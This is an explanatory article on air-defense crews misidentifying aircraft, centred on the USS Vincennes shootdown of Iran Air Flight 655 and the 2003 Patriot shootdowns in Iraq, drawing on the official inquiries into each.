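# Air-defense shootdowns of civilian and friendly aircraft misidentified as hostile

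## How an air-defense crew decides that an aircraft is hostile

Air-defense crews protect ships, troops and cities from aircraft and missiles. They must identify attackers from marks on a screen, usually without seeing the aircraft, and several times they have destroyed airliners or friendly aircraft by mistake. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board. In March and April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Vincennes crew misidentified the airliner even though the ship's computers held correct data, whereas Patriot's own software misidentified the Tornado.

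### Aegis and Patriot

Vincennes carried Aegis, the US Navy system that links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Its computers kept a record of every object the radar found. The crew worked at consoles in the combat information center, a dark room inside the ship. An operator who selected an object saw a read-out of its identity, course, speed, altitude and range. The captain and his senior officers faced four displays, each 42 inches square, which showed every aircraft as a symbol with a line for its course and speed. Operators could add a tag of up to 24 characters beside a symbol. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry into the shootdown, noted in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) that these large displays could not show altitude as it changed. The captain had to look down at a read-out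 or rely on what he heard over his headset to know whether an aircraft was climbing or diving.

Aegis also could not tell one type of aircraft from another. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out in his endorsement of the inquiry that nobody had ever advertised it as able to. Radar operators could not judge a contact's size, so an Airbus and a fighter looked alike until someone typed in an identifying tag.

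A Patriot battery does similar work on land with far fewer people. It has several launchers, a generator and one radar, which steers its beam electronically and can search, track and guide missiles at the same time. The crew, three people according to U.S. Air Forces Central, sit in the engagement control station, a shelter on the back of a truck. An officer authorizes fire and an enlisted soldier launches the missile, according to the U.S. Army's description of that soldier's job, *MOS 14E* (2019). A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries and can pass them information from other radars.

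Patriot automates more of the decision than Aegis did on Vincennes, because salvos of incoming missiles leave people very little time. A crew can set identification to automatic or manual. It can also set engagement to semi-automatic, in which a person orders each launch, or automatic, in which the software launches at whatever meets its criteria unless an operator stops it. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operation in Iraq as "largely automatic" and added that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

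### One contact, from detection to launch

Take an aircraft that leaves a coastal airfield 48 nautical miles from a cruiser and flies straight towards it at 360 knots, which is six miles a minute. (Flight 655 was much the same: the radar found it at 47 miles, and it reached about 380 knots.)

The equipment detects an aircraft automatically. When a computer determines that a series of echoes comes from a single object, it opens a track, a numbered record of the object's position, course, speed and altitude. Crews refer to aircraft by track number, and ships exchange the numbers over a data link, so a number can be reassigned to a different aircraft. Flight 655 began as track 4474 and became 4131 while it was still some 30 miles off. A few minutes later, an operator who called up 4474 got a different aircraft, 110 miles away.

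Identification friend or foe (IFF) queries are also mostly automatic. The ship sends a coded radio signal, and the aircraft's transponder sends back a code. Aegis matches each reply its computers collect to a track. On Vincennes, an operator could also query an aircraft by hand through a separate box, the remote control indicator. The box picked up replies from only one chosen distance, which the operator had to adjust as the aircraft moved. If he forgot, the box might show a reply from a different aircraft.

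People on the ship and software at the battery classified the tracks, meaning they chose a label for each one. A sailor at a tracking console labeled Flight 655 "unknown-assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. Patriot's software compares a track's flight path and other features, including a missing IFF reply, with stored descriptions of threats, then shows the crew the result as a symbol. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that the stored description of anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's own emissions, was far too broad. The description covered missile types from all over the world, and a Tornado coming down to land matched it.

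Next, if time allows, a sailor radios the aircraft on the military and international distress frequencies, reads out its course, speed and position, and asks it to turn away. The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry conceded that a ship's crew cannot know whether a pilot has heard unless he answers or turns. It also found that the 1988 warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. Following a warning could be dangerous. On 8 June 1988, a British Airways pilot near Dubai turned as USS Halyburton directed and nearly collided with another airliner.

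A ship can also point its missile-guidance radar at the contact. Fighters usually carry a receiver that alerts the pilot to this, and airliners normally do not, so a contact that does not react may be a determined attacker or a passenger jet whose crew have noticed nothing. The commander of the frigate USS Sides tried this on Flight 655 and got no reaction. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that the commander saw a steady climb and no fighter radar signals, and decided that the aircraft was an airliner. If a Patriot battery has labeled a contact an anti-radiation missile, the crew may not try to warn it, because a missile has no pilot.

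Only people assess intent on a ship like Vincennes, and they do it under the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when a unit may or must use force. American commanders in the Gulf could fire first if they saw hostile intent, meaning behavior that they judged to show an imminent attack. The captain of Vincennes also asked his superior, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, to concur, and Less did so on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. Less had no usable live data link to check what the captain told him, so his permission was based on the same misidentification as the request.

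Patriot batteries in Iraq were assigned to stop ballistic missiles and had no general air-defense role, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Once the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the crew could fire without asking anyone for permission.

Launching a missile takes a few human actions and a great deal of computing. On Vincennes, one sailor pressed a button to authorize firing and the captain turned a key, and the computers then guided the missiles. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also made its own decision to launch.

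### What IFF can prove

IFF works in several modes, which differ in who uses them and how easily somebody else could send the same reply.

| Mode | Who uses it | What a reply supports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Military aircraft; not encrypted | Probably military, but not whose or what type |
| 3 | Civil and military aircraft | Very little, since any aircraft can send it |
| 4 and 5 | Military aircraft; encrypted | Almost certainly a friend |

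A correct encrypted reply is therefore strong enough evidence to clear an aircraft as friendly, but a reply cannot show that an aircraft is an enemy, whatever its mode. The F-14 label on Flight 655 began with a single Mode 2 reply with the code 1100. American intelligence had linked that code to Iranian F-14s, but the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner was sending a Mode 3 code, but this did not clear it, because Iranian military pilots also used Mode 3 and sometimes flew along civil air routes.

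Failure to reply to an interrogation is even weaker evidence that an aircraft is hostile, because its transponder may have failed, its codes may be out of date, or the unit asking may lack the right codes. These problems were well known before the invasion of Iraq. The Air Land Sea Application Center's *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), a manual for all four US services, called Mode 4 the primary means of identifying friendly forces. It also suggested what commanders might do when Mode 4 was not working normally, such as changing the rules of engagement or relying more on data links. Three months later, the battery that shot down the Tornado had a working Mode 4 interrogator but no Mode 1 codes and no direct link to its battalion. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without a cockpit warning. In *A System Theoretic Safety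 Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis on the accident, McCarthy (2013) concluded that the battery depended on a single source of identification, which failed.

The U.S. Department of Defense inquiry considered visual identification the only positive way to tell an airliner from a possible attacker. This requires a fighter already in the air nearby, and the Navy did not have enough aircraft to keep one there all the time.

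### Labels, types and intentions

"Unknown" means that the crew have a track but have not identified it. "Assumed hostile" means that nobody has identified the aircraft, but the crew will treat it as an enemy until something clears it. "Hostile" means that the aircraft has been declared an enemy, because someone has identified it as one or because it has attacked or seems about to. None of these labels is an order to shoot. US doctrine, as set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), distinguishes the authority to identify a contact from the authority to commit forces against it and the authority to engage it.

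How much the labels differ in practice is debatable. Crowe thought the F-14 tag had changed little, since without it the airliner would have stayed "unidentified assumed hostile" and the captain would have had to treat it the same way. That may be true of the captain, but it is harder to believe of Less, whose first reason for concurring was that Vincennes had identified the aircraft as an F-14. Whether or not Crowe was right, the presumption of hostility leaves it to the pilot to show that he is not a threat, though he may not know that anyone suspects him.

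A crew that correctly identifies an aircraft's type still does not know whether it is hostile. An F-14's pilot may be on patrol with no intention of attacking, and the inquiry pointed out that someone could use an airliner for a suicide attack. Crews therefore judge intent from the aircraft's behavior, including whether it is closing, descending or speeding up, whether it answers, and whether its radar is on. Innocent flights also do several of these things. Vincennes had maneuvered to within a mile of the center of the air route from Bandar Abbas, so any airliner following that route would have flown almost straight at the ship.

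Fogarty's team proposed telling Iran that no navy was "capable of assessing the intentions of an aircraft in flight". They suggested that American ships should presume an aircraft flying to or from Iran harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. A height limit replaces a guess about the pilot's intentions with something radar can measure, but it would not have helped Flight 655, whose assigned altitude was 14,000 feet.

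### Two errors and a shrinking clock

A crew can raise a false alarm by treating a harmless aircraft as hostile, as happened on Vincennes. It can also make the opposite error, called a miss, by treating a hostile aircraft as harmless or responding too late. The officers in the Gulf had in mind a recent miss by the frigate USS Stark, which did not fire at an Iraqi jet that hit it with missiles on 17 May 1987 and killed 37 sailors.

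More information usually makes both errors less likely, but the aircraft gets closer while the crew gathers it. The aircraft in the earlier example is 48 miles away and closing at six miles a minute. If it can release its weapon at 12 miles, a little inside the 13-mile maximum range of Iran's Maverick missiles, and the ship's own missile needs half a minute to reach it, the last useful shot has to leave the ship when the aircraft is 15 miles away, because the aircraft covers three miles in that half minute. If the captain wants time for a second shot in case the first fails, he must fire the first at 18 miles. That leaves him five minutes, while the aircraft covers the 30 miles in between.

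Each check uses up some of those five minutes. The aircraft comes three miles closer during a radio warning and a half-minute wait for an answer. If it flies twice as fast, it covers six miles during each missile's flight, so the crew has to fire the first shot when it is 24 miles away, and the captain has two minutes in all. Long-range radar normally gives the crew more time than this, but not when the airfield is so close that the aircraft first appears at 48 miles. Only seeing the aircraft release a weapon would settle whether it is hostile, and by then it is too late to prevent the attack. The crew therefore has to decide whether to fire without being certain. How likely it should be that the aircraft is hostile before they fire depends on how many of the aircraft they see are hostile and on how much harm each kind of error would do.

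In practice, a crew has less time to decide than the aircraft's distance and speed would allow. The Vincennes detected Flight 655 about seven minutes before its captain decided to fire, but he heard of a possible threat only in the last four minutes, while he was fighting Iranian gunboats. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide.

Firing early is not always safer. The Ministry of Defence concluded that if the crew in Kuwait had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The captain of Vincennes, however, did wait. He had told Less that he would fire at 20 miles but launched at about ten. In the minute and a half between, his crew told him that the aircraft was descending when their own consoles showed it climbing.

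## Whether the decision to fire on Iran Air 655 was justified

Captain Will Rogers, who commanded Vincennes, had a recent example of what could happen to a captain who held his fire. In 1987, the frigate Stark was in international waters in the Gulf when a radar aircraft warned her crew that an Iraqi fighter was approaching. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, her captain, Glenn Brindel, knew about the fighter by 8:05 p.m., when it was still about 200 miles away. Nobody on Stark fired, and the fighter's two Exocet missiles killed 37 of her sailors and wounded another 21. The attack was itself a misidentification. The Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that the Iraqi pilot thought his target was inside a war zone that Iran had declared, and so was either Iranian or helping Iran.

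Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who investigated for the Navy, concluded that Stark could have defended herself "without requiring the ship to absorb the first hit", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. The Navy reprimanded Brindel, who blamed the ship's radar, and his weapons officer, Lieutenant Basil Moncrief. Brindel had to retire at a lower rank, which would cost him more than $100,000 in retirement pay, and Moncrief left the service without a pension, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stark Capt. Reprimanded, Won't Be Court-Martialed*.

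After the attack, commanders in the Gulf received revised rules of engagement. Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry that captains did not have to be shot at before responding and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships and people. In September 1987 the Joint Chiefs of Staff also issued a notice telling pilots to listen on the distress frequencies and warning that an aircraft that did not answer, or that flew in a threatening way, might come under fire. The new rules were clear about the danger of failing to stop an attacker. It is harder to tell how sure a captain had to be that an aircraft was hostile before firing, because the Pentagon deleted nearly all the text of the rules from the report it released.

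### Three official opinions

The three senior officers who reviewed Rogers's decision within seven weeks of the shootdown all thought he had acted reasonably, given what his crew told him and how little time he had. They disagreed about whether he would have fired without the crew's mistakes. Fogarty finished his investigation on 28 July 1988. General George Crist, the head of U.S. Central Command, endorsed it with some changes on 5 August, and Crowe added his own endorsement on 18 August.

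Fogarty found that Rogers had acted "in a prudent manner" and recommended that the Navy discipline nobody. He listed sixteen considerations behind the decision, including the memory of Stark and the possibility of a suicide attack. At least four of the sixteen were false. The airliner had not sent the military code that the crew associated with F-14s, it was not descending, it had not veered towards the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery, which was fighting alongside Vincennes, and it was not maneuvering to attack. Its recorded course stayed between 202 and 211 degrees throughout. Fogarty also wrote that Aegis had worked as designed, and that if Rogers had relied only on the ship's own data he "might not have engaged". Both findings can be true, because a captain can act prudently on wrong information, but together they make the conduct of the people who informed him much more important.

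Crist looked closely at the conduct of Rogers's chief adviser on air defense. The adviser heard a petty officer shout that the aircraft was descending and repeated this to Rogers as fact, without checking the console in front of him, which would have shown it climbing. Crist thought this last report "may have been pivotal" and sent the adviser a letter of censure that did not go into his record. He also thought that Rogers had unknowingly removed a safeguard. Rogers had seated his best air-defense officer next to him and given that man's usual post to someone still inexperienced in it, which left nobody to double-check the console operators' reports.

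Crowe put the principal blame on Iran for letting an airliner take off and fly into a gunfight, and argued that none of the crew's errors had been critical. He claimed that the F-14 label had changed little, that a civil transponder code would not have cleared the aircraft, and that being inside an air corridor meant little because corridors cover more than half of the Gulf. He called the altitude reports "by far the most puzzling mistake", but pointed out that an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet was still low enough to attack. Apart from these errors, he said, Rogers faced six problems that he could neither control nor discount: the fight with the gunboats, the takeoff from a military airfield, the direct approach, the lack of radar emissions that could identify the aircraft, the unanswered warnings and the shortage of time.

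Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, took Crowe's side and withdrew the letter of censure. He told reporters that the errors, even taken together, "do not appear to change the picture in a decisive way", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Shortly after the shootdown, Crowe had said that Aegis tracked the aircraft descending towards the ship at 7,500 feet, but Time reported in August that the ship's data contradicted him. Once it was clear that the airliner had been climbing, the government could no longer argue that it had behaved like an attacker, so it argued that Rogers would have been right to fire either way.

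Rogers kept his command, and at the end of his tour the Navy gave him the Legion of Merit, a senior decoration. His case isn't fully comparable to Brindel's, because Sharp had accused Brindel of laxness and nobody accused Rogers of that. But an officer comparing the two could easily conclude that the Navy would sooner forgive a captain for firing on a harmless aircraft than for failing to fire on a hostile one.

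### Whether the errors mattered

Rogers's decision not to fire at 20 miles is one test of Crowe's argument. By then he had Less's permission to fire, and his air-defense adviser was urging him to do so. He believed the aircraft was an F-14. He was already fighting gunboats, and the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was flying straight at him and had not answered any warning. Crist explained that Rogers held off because the ship had not detected a fighter's radar. So almost everything on Crowe's list was present at 20 miles, along with an F-14 identification that should have made the aircraft seem more threatening, and Rogers still did not think it was enough. Crowe listed the lack of radar emissions among the problems that led Rogers to fire, but at 20 miles it was Rogers's reason for holding back.

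Over the next ten miles, the aircraft came within range of the Maverick missiles that Iranian jets could carry, and the crew began to report that it was descending. Crowe's argument requires that the distance was decisive, while Crist suspected that the reported descent was. *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported Crowe's answer to Crist, which was that news of the descent came after Rogers already had permission to fire, and only 20 to 30 seconds before he did so. The permission proves little, because Rogers had it when he chose to wait. The timing, if anything, supports Crist, because the report of the descent reached Rogers within the window of less than a minute in which Crist placed his actual decision. Crowe himself recommended that a senior officer should confirm such reports in future, particularly those that "change conditions just as the Captain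 is approaching the firing point", which is difficult to reconcile with the view that this report did not matter.

Still, the aircraft's distance alone might have been enough for Rogers to fire. He testified that altitude was only one piece of information among many. Even if he had known the aircraft was climbing past 12,000 feet, it was still coming towards him without answering warnings and was already inside missile range, and he would soon have lost his last good chance to fire. Some captains would have fired in that situation. The evidence supports little more than Fogarty's statement that Rogers "might not have engaged".

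A second test is the judgment of Commander David Carlson, captain of the frigate Sides, which was about 18 miles away. He saw nearly the same picture over the data link, including the F-14 label, and had correct altitudes. *USS Vincennes Case Study*, David Evans's 1993 article in the naval journal Proceedings, gives Carlson's own account. Besides the climb and the lack of radar signals, Carlson said he considered that the contact was slow and well inside his missiles' reach, and that no F-14 had ever attacked a ship. He took it for an F-14 and thought it harmless. Neither his account nor the inquiry supports Cox's statement that he decided it was an airliner. Some of his crew had recognized the transponder code as an airline's, but he learned this only after the Vincennes's missiles had hit.

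So the F-14 label did not compel anyone to fire, and an officer who had the correct altitude saw no attack. But the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, which questioned Carlson within weeks, recorded that he relied partly on how far from Sides the aircraft would pass, and it was not flying at his ship. His emphasis on the climb appears in the interview five years later. He also had no gunboats to fight. His judgment therefore shows that a calm officer could read the contact correctly, but we can't tell from it what he would have done in Rogers's position.

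An ordinary airliner that happened to leave Bandar Abbas behind schedule on the morning of a sea battle could have presented all six of the problems Crowe cited. If those problems were enough to justify firing, Vincennes would have shot down Flight 655 even with a flawless crew. The fault would then lie with the practice of presuming an unidentified aircraft hostile, rather than with the crew. Whether that presumption was sensible depends on how often such aircraft are hostile, and Crowe gave no estimate.

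### The gunboats and Iranian waters

The critics' main reply to Crowe is that Rogers did control some of the six problems, because he had chosen to chase the gunboats. The chase became a public controversy in July 1992, when Newsweek and ABC's Nightline reported that Vincennes had been inside Iranian waters and suggested that the United States had been provoking Iran to help Iraq. President Reagan had told Congress in 1988 that the ship was in international waters. In 1992 the Pentagon acknowledged that she had been in Iranian waters at least part of the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inquiry Into U.S. Account of Iran Jet Downing Sought* (1992). Rogers continued to deny it on television that week.

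Evans compiled a timetable from the ship's data, a Navy video and testimony. By ship's time, the chase seems to have started at about 9:16, when the boats were at least seven miles away. At 9:39 Rogers asked for permission to fire, saying the boats were closing on him. He crossed into Iranian waters at about 9:40 and received permission at 9:41. The boats did not turn towards him until 9:42, according to Crowe's 1992 testimony to Congress. Vincennes opened fire on the boats at 9:43, and Flight 655 began its takeoff at 9:47.

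If the 9:42 figure is correct, Rogers received permission partly on the basis of wrong information. According to the U.S. Department of Defense inquiry, Less's headquarters asked Rogers to verify that the boats were not leaving, and he answered that they were closing. Some evidence supports Rogers, though. Montgomery's captain also reported that two of the boats appeared to be closing, and sailors on both ships reported small-arms fire. Evans replied that the video shows the Iranian rounds falling hundreds of yards short, 45 seconds after Vincennes had started shooting.

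The reason for going north is also disputed. Rogers told Evans that he wanted his helicopter, which had reported coming under fire, back under the protection of his missiles. Evans thought this made little sense, because the helicopter was already within range of the missiles and could fly three times as fast as the ship could sail. The pilot had also admitted to the inquiry that he flew within two or three miles of the boats, despite orders to stay four miles away. Cox, writing as the Navy's historian, accepts much of this. He says that ten rounds were fired ahead of the helicopter, probably as a warning. He also says that the ship broke standing orders by entering Iranian waters and that Less did not know it was there.

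Carlson thought Rogers had shown the same tendency a month earlier. On 2 June, Vincennes came close to an Iranian frigate that was lawfully searching a merchant ship, and Rogers ordered Sides to take up a position behind it. Captain Robert Hattan, who commanded Sides until Carlson took over, protested that this would inflame the situation, and headquarters told Vincennes to back off. In his memoir, Rogers dated the incident to 14 June and described himself as the cautious one. He later conceded that the date was wrong. Carlson was an opponent of Rogers and gave his account five years after the event, but Hattan told Evans much the same story.

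Rogers answered his critics in Proceedings. By then he no longer denied entering Iranian waters. He argued that he had seen hostile intent while still in international waters, and that the right of self-defense, recognized in Article 51 of the UN Charter, allowed him to follow the boats. He added that Carlson had not raised his objections at the inquiry and, if he had understood the situation so well, should have told Rogers at the time. Carlson said he had told the investigators there was enough information to prevent the shootdown. But he largely accepted that he should have spoken up at the time. He had assumed that an Aegis cruiser's crew must know something he didn't, and he told Evans that he should have pushed for another look.

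Crowe testified that the ship's location played no part in the decision to fire at the airliner, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Adm. Crowe Denies Vincennes Sought to Provoke Attacks* (1992). That is surely right in a narrow sense, since an approaching aircraft looks the same on either side of a territorial line. But Fogarty himself wrote that the boats Rogers was fighting had left him very little time to check what his crew were telling him about the aircraft, and a jammed gun forced the ship into a violent turn while the crew were trying to identify it. Evans argued that Rogers would have had more time to sort out the boats and the aircraft if he had approached more slowly. That criticism stands even if there was no cover-up or secret plan to provoke Iran, though the evidence for such a plan is much thinner. Crowe admitted that the military had carried out some secret operations but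 said it had reported them to Congress, and Rogers said he knew of no orders to provoke anyone.

Rogers also had a reasonable case for engaging the boats. Iranian boats had attacked a Danish ship the day before and were harassing merchant ships again that morning, and Fogarty found that Rogers had applied the rules of engagement correctly against them. But Crowe said an Aegis cruiser was sent to the Gulf because of the threat from Iran's shore-based Silkworm missiles. Using it to chase small boats put it close to an airport and left Rogers less attention for aircraft.

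### The warnings

Crowe treated the airliner's silence as one of the problems Rogers could not discount, and called its crew "significantly negligent" for not listening on the distress frequency. Fogarty was less critical, and thought the pilot was probably not listening because he was busy climbing and talking to air traffic controllers.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, investigated at Iran's request and reported in December 1988. Both sides have used its findings. Rogers cited its finding that Iran Air had required its crews in the Gulf to monitor the civil distress frequency at all times since September 1986. Ghasemi (2004), in *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, cites its finding that the ship sent its warnings on the wrong frequency and addressed them to an F-14 that did not exist. That description fits most of the warnings but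 not all. Cox counts seven on the military distress frequency, three on the civil one and none on the frequencies that air traffic controllers use. According to Ghasemi, Vincennes had no equipment for air traffic control frequencies, although the pilot was speaking English on one of them seconds before the launch. The Navy later fitted ships in the area with radios that could tune to them.

Even a pilot listening to the right frequency might not have understood that the warnings were for him. According to Evans, the Navy told ICAO that only one of them could not have been mistaken for a message to another aircraft. Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the launch, and it included the airliner's transponder code. The earlier warnings from Vincennes on that frequency gave a course and speed and were addressed to an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft. Fogarty proposed a standard wording that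 put the transponder code near the start. Crist rejected the change because he considered the revised warning already in use adequate.

The pilot may well have broken a rule by not listening. That matters for blame, but much less for judging whether the silence meant an attack, as Rogers had to do. The silence was some evidence of an attack, because a British Airways pilot had answered a similar warning in June. But an innocent pilot with a heavy workload had about 40 seconds to hear a message that was unmistakably for him, so Rogers should have expected roughly the same silence from an airliner.

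### Iran's claim and the settlement

Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately, and Cox reports that Iranians still believe this. The evidence is strongly against it. Before the launch, the crew of Vincennes addressed the aircraft by radio as an Iranian F-14, and Less and the crew of Sides heard them identify it as one. Afterwards the Vincennes crew reported shooting down an F-14. Carlson and Evans, who are among the harshest American critics of Rogers, describe the shootdown as a reckless captain's terrible mistake. Newsweek's allegation of a secret war concerned the fights with Iranian forces, and the Los Angeles Times account of it describes the airliner's destruction as a mistake made in the resulting tension.

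The UN Security Council expressed its distress on 20 July 1988, in a unanimous resolution that welcomed the ICAO investigation. Reagan had already offered compensation to the victims' families as a humanitarian gesture, explicitly without accepting legal liability. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1989, and the two governments settled on 22 February 1996, before the court had ruled. According to Ghasemi, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the 248 Iranians who died, at $300,000 for each wage earner and $150,000 for each of the others. It again described the payment as voluntary and denied responsibility for the shootdown.

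## The 2003 Patriot shootdowns: what the inquiries established

The Patriot crews in Iraq in 2003 were in a harder position than the Vincennes crew, who could have corrected their mistake about the airliner's altitude by reading their own consoles. The Patriot software produced the wrong label, and the Army had trained the crews to trust it. Patriot batteries destroyed two allied aircraft that spring, and an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar that he mistook for an enemy's. The Royal Air Force and US Central Command, which ran the war, both investigated, and the Defense Science Board later reviewed Patriot's overall performance. The inquiries established which label each downed aircraft received, but Central Command did not publicly explain how the second, a Navy F/A-18, came to look like a missile.

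### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003 (22 March GMT), Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in Tornado ZG710 after a mission over Iraq. Their aircraft, the second of a pair of Tornados, had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit it at 17,938 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF Board of Inquiry's findings, both men died instantly.

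The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles. Their battery had engaged one the day before, according to the aviation news site FlightGlobal, and that night they had up to 50 tracks to monitor. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight path matched the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's screen displayed the symbol for one coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF, got no reply and fired.

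The Ministry of Defence said the crew had about one minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, reports that three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction, and that the battery queried the aircraft again before firing a single missile. Both figures may be right, since the checks and the missile's flight took time, but the ministry did not say when the minute began.

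Theodore Postol, an MIT professor who had exposed Patriot's poor record in the 1991 Gulf War, thought the one-minute figure made the official account harder to accept. In The Register's *Patriot missile*, he pointed out that the only anti-radiation missile in the region was the American HARM, which flies at about twice the speed of sound, while the Tornado would have been flying at no more than about 0.8 times that speed. He estimated that a HARM with a minute left to fly would have been 25 to 30 miles away, and the Tornado only 10 to 15. FlightGlobal gives the range of the shot as 25 kilometers, or about 15 miles, which fits the Tornado much better than a HARM. The software had apparently classified a subsonic aircraft as a supersonic weapon, and Postol wanted the Army to explain how.

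The software may have classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile because its criteria were broad enough to cover such missiles from all over the world, which may well include slow ones. The RAF Board's main criticism of the software was that the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Board did not publish the speeds or dive angles that the software used, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

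The rules of engagement let the crew fire in self-defense at any track the software classified as an anti-radiation missile, without a further test. The Ministry of Defence reported that these rules were "not robust enough" to stop a crew from engaging a friendly aircraft that the software had mislabeled. Captain Rogers on Vincennes, by contrast, had to weigh the contact's course, silence and distance before he could call it hostile.

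The Patriot crew could have held their fire, which would probably have saved the Tornado. But if the symbol on their display had been right and an anti-radiation missile was approaching, they might have lost their radar and possibly their lives by waiting. Their training had concentrated on recognizing threats in general rather than spotting false alarms, so it did little to help them tell which situation they were in.

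### What "autonomous" meant

The RAF Board listed "autonomous" operation of the battery among the causes of the accident. A Patriot battery operates autonomously in this sense when it is cut off from its battalion, though its crew still decide whether to launch.

This battery was operating alone because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, which had proper voice and data links. McCarthy thought this relay was too slow to have helped check the Tornado. The RAF Board thought a crew with a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have recognized the Tornado as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

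The flight path and the missing IFF reply caused the system to misclassify the aircraft, and the battery's isolation made the error harder to correct. FlightGlobal overstated the role of autonomous operation when it reported that this caused the misclassification. The battalion had one chance to help beforehand. McCarthy argued that headquarters could have told the crew over the relay to narrow the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, and the crew could have typed in the new values.

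The isolation also affected IFF. A battalion normally sends its batteries their IFF codes over the data link, including those for Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Without the link, the crew would have had to get the codes elsewhere and enter them manually. The RAF Board counted the missing codes as one of the causes.

### The silent transponder

A Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot. The ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, and the navigator checked the switches at the proper times. A ground-based RAF missile unit that regularly queried departing aircraft did not log a fault, but it did not report the Tornado either. The RAF Board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. It ruled out battle damage and concluded that the navigator had not turned the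 equipment off, which left an undetected power failure as the most likely explanation. The aircrew had a procedure for returning without a working IFF, but they could use it only if they knew the IFF had failed.

The missing Mode 1 codes would have helped only if the fault in the Tornado's IFF set was confined to Mode 4. If the whole set had lost power, the aircraft could not have answered in Mode 1 either. The Ministry of Defence said only that the lack of codes made the accident more probable.

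Postol doubted that anyone could be sure the Tornado's IFF had failed. He told The Register that, on a careful reading of the British summary, the battery's data recorder had not been running. If so, the only evidence that the crew had queried the aircraft properly would be their own account. The RAF Board had the Tornado's recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries, but the summary mentions no recording from the battery. McCarthy, however, noted that the battery was equipped with a recorder. The Board also reported that the battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working throughout, but did not give its evidence. The Board's explanation is still likelier, because investigators found no reply to anyone's query, and they should have found one if the Tornado's transponder had worked all night.

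The two governments published their findings in May 2004 but emphasized different causes. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder. Central Command found that the Patriot crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement, saw no negligence and disciplined nobody. Caplin (2004), a British junior defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft, and that no single cause was to blame. The RAF Board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot or how the Army operated it, and one was the Tornado's IFF. The other two were misleading instructions for flying without IFF and an approach procedure that did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries.

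The British list explains the cause better, because some transponders will fail in any war. If a battery fires on any aircraft that descends steeply enough and doesn't reply, it will eventually shoot down a friendly one.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

Many allied pilots came to fear Patriot more than Iraq's missiles. Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, as quoted by the website Trench Art, describes pilots who released decoys and maneuvered hard when a Patriot radar locked on to them, and called controllers in AWACS radar aircraft to get the battery to stop.

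A US Air Force F-16 pilot was flying about 30 miles south of Najaf when he found that a ground radar was tracking him, and he fired a HARM anti-radiation missile at it. The missile knocked out the radar of an American Patriot battery but injured nobody.

The best-supported date for the incident is 24 March, which the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*, StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) and NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* all give. The Washington Post's report from the time, quoted in *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003), also places it a day after the loss of the Tornado. FlightGlobal gives 25 March. Time zones may explain the difference, as they do for the Tornado, but none of these accounts gives the hour.

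Accounts of what the battery was doing conflict. The Los Angeles Times reported that it had locked on to the F-16 and was preparing to fire. StrategyPage reported that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the system on automatic, and that the software apparently recognized the F-16 by its IFF reply. Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter traveling with a Patriot unit, saw the HARM hit. In an account reprinted by The Register, he recalled that everyone around him thought at first that they were under mortar attack. That confusion may be the source of the mortar fire in StrategyPage's account. Neither the Times's version nor StrategyPage's is solid enough to establish how the software had classified the F-16 or whether anyone meant to shoot at it.

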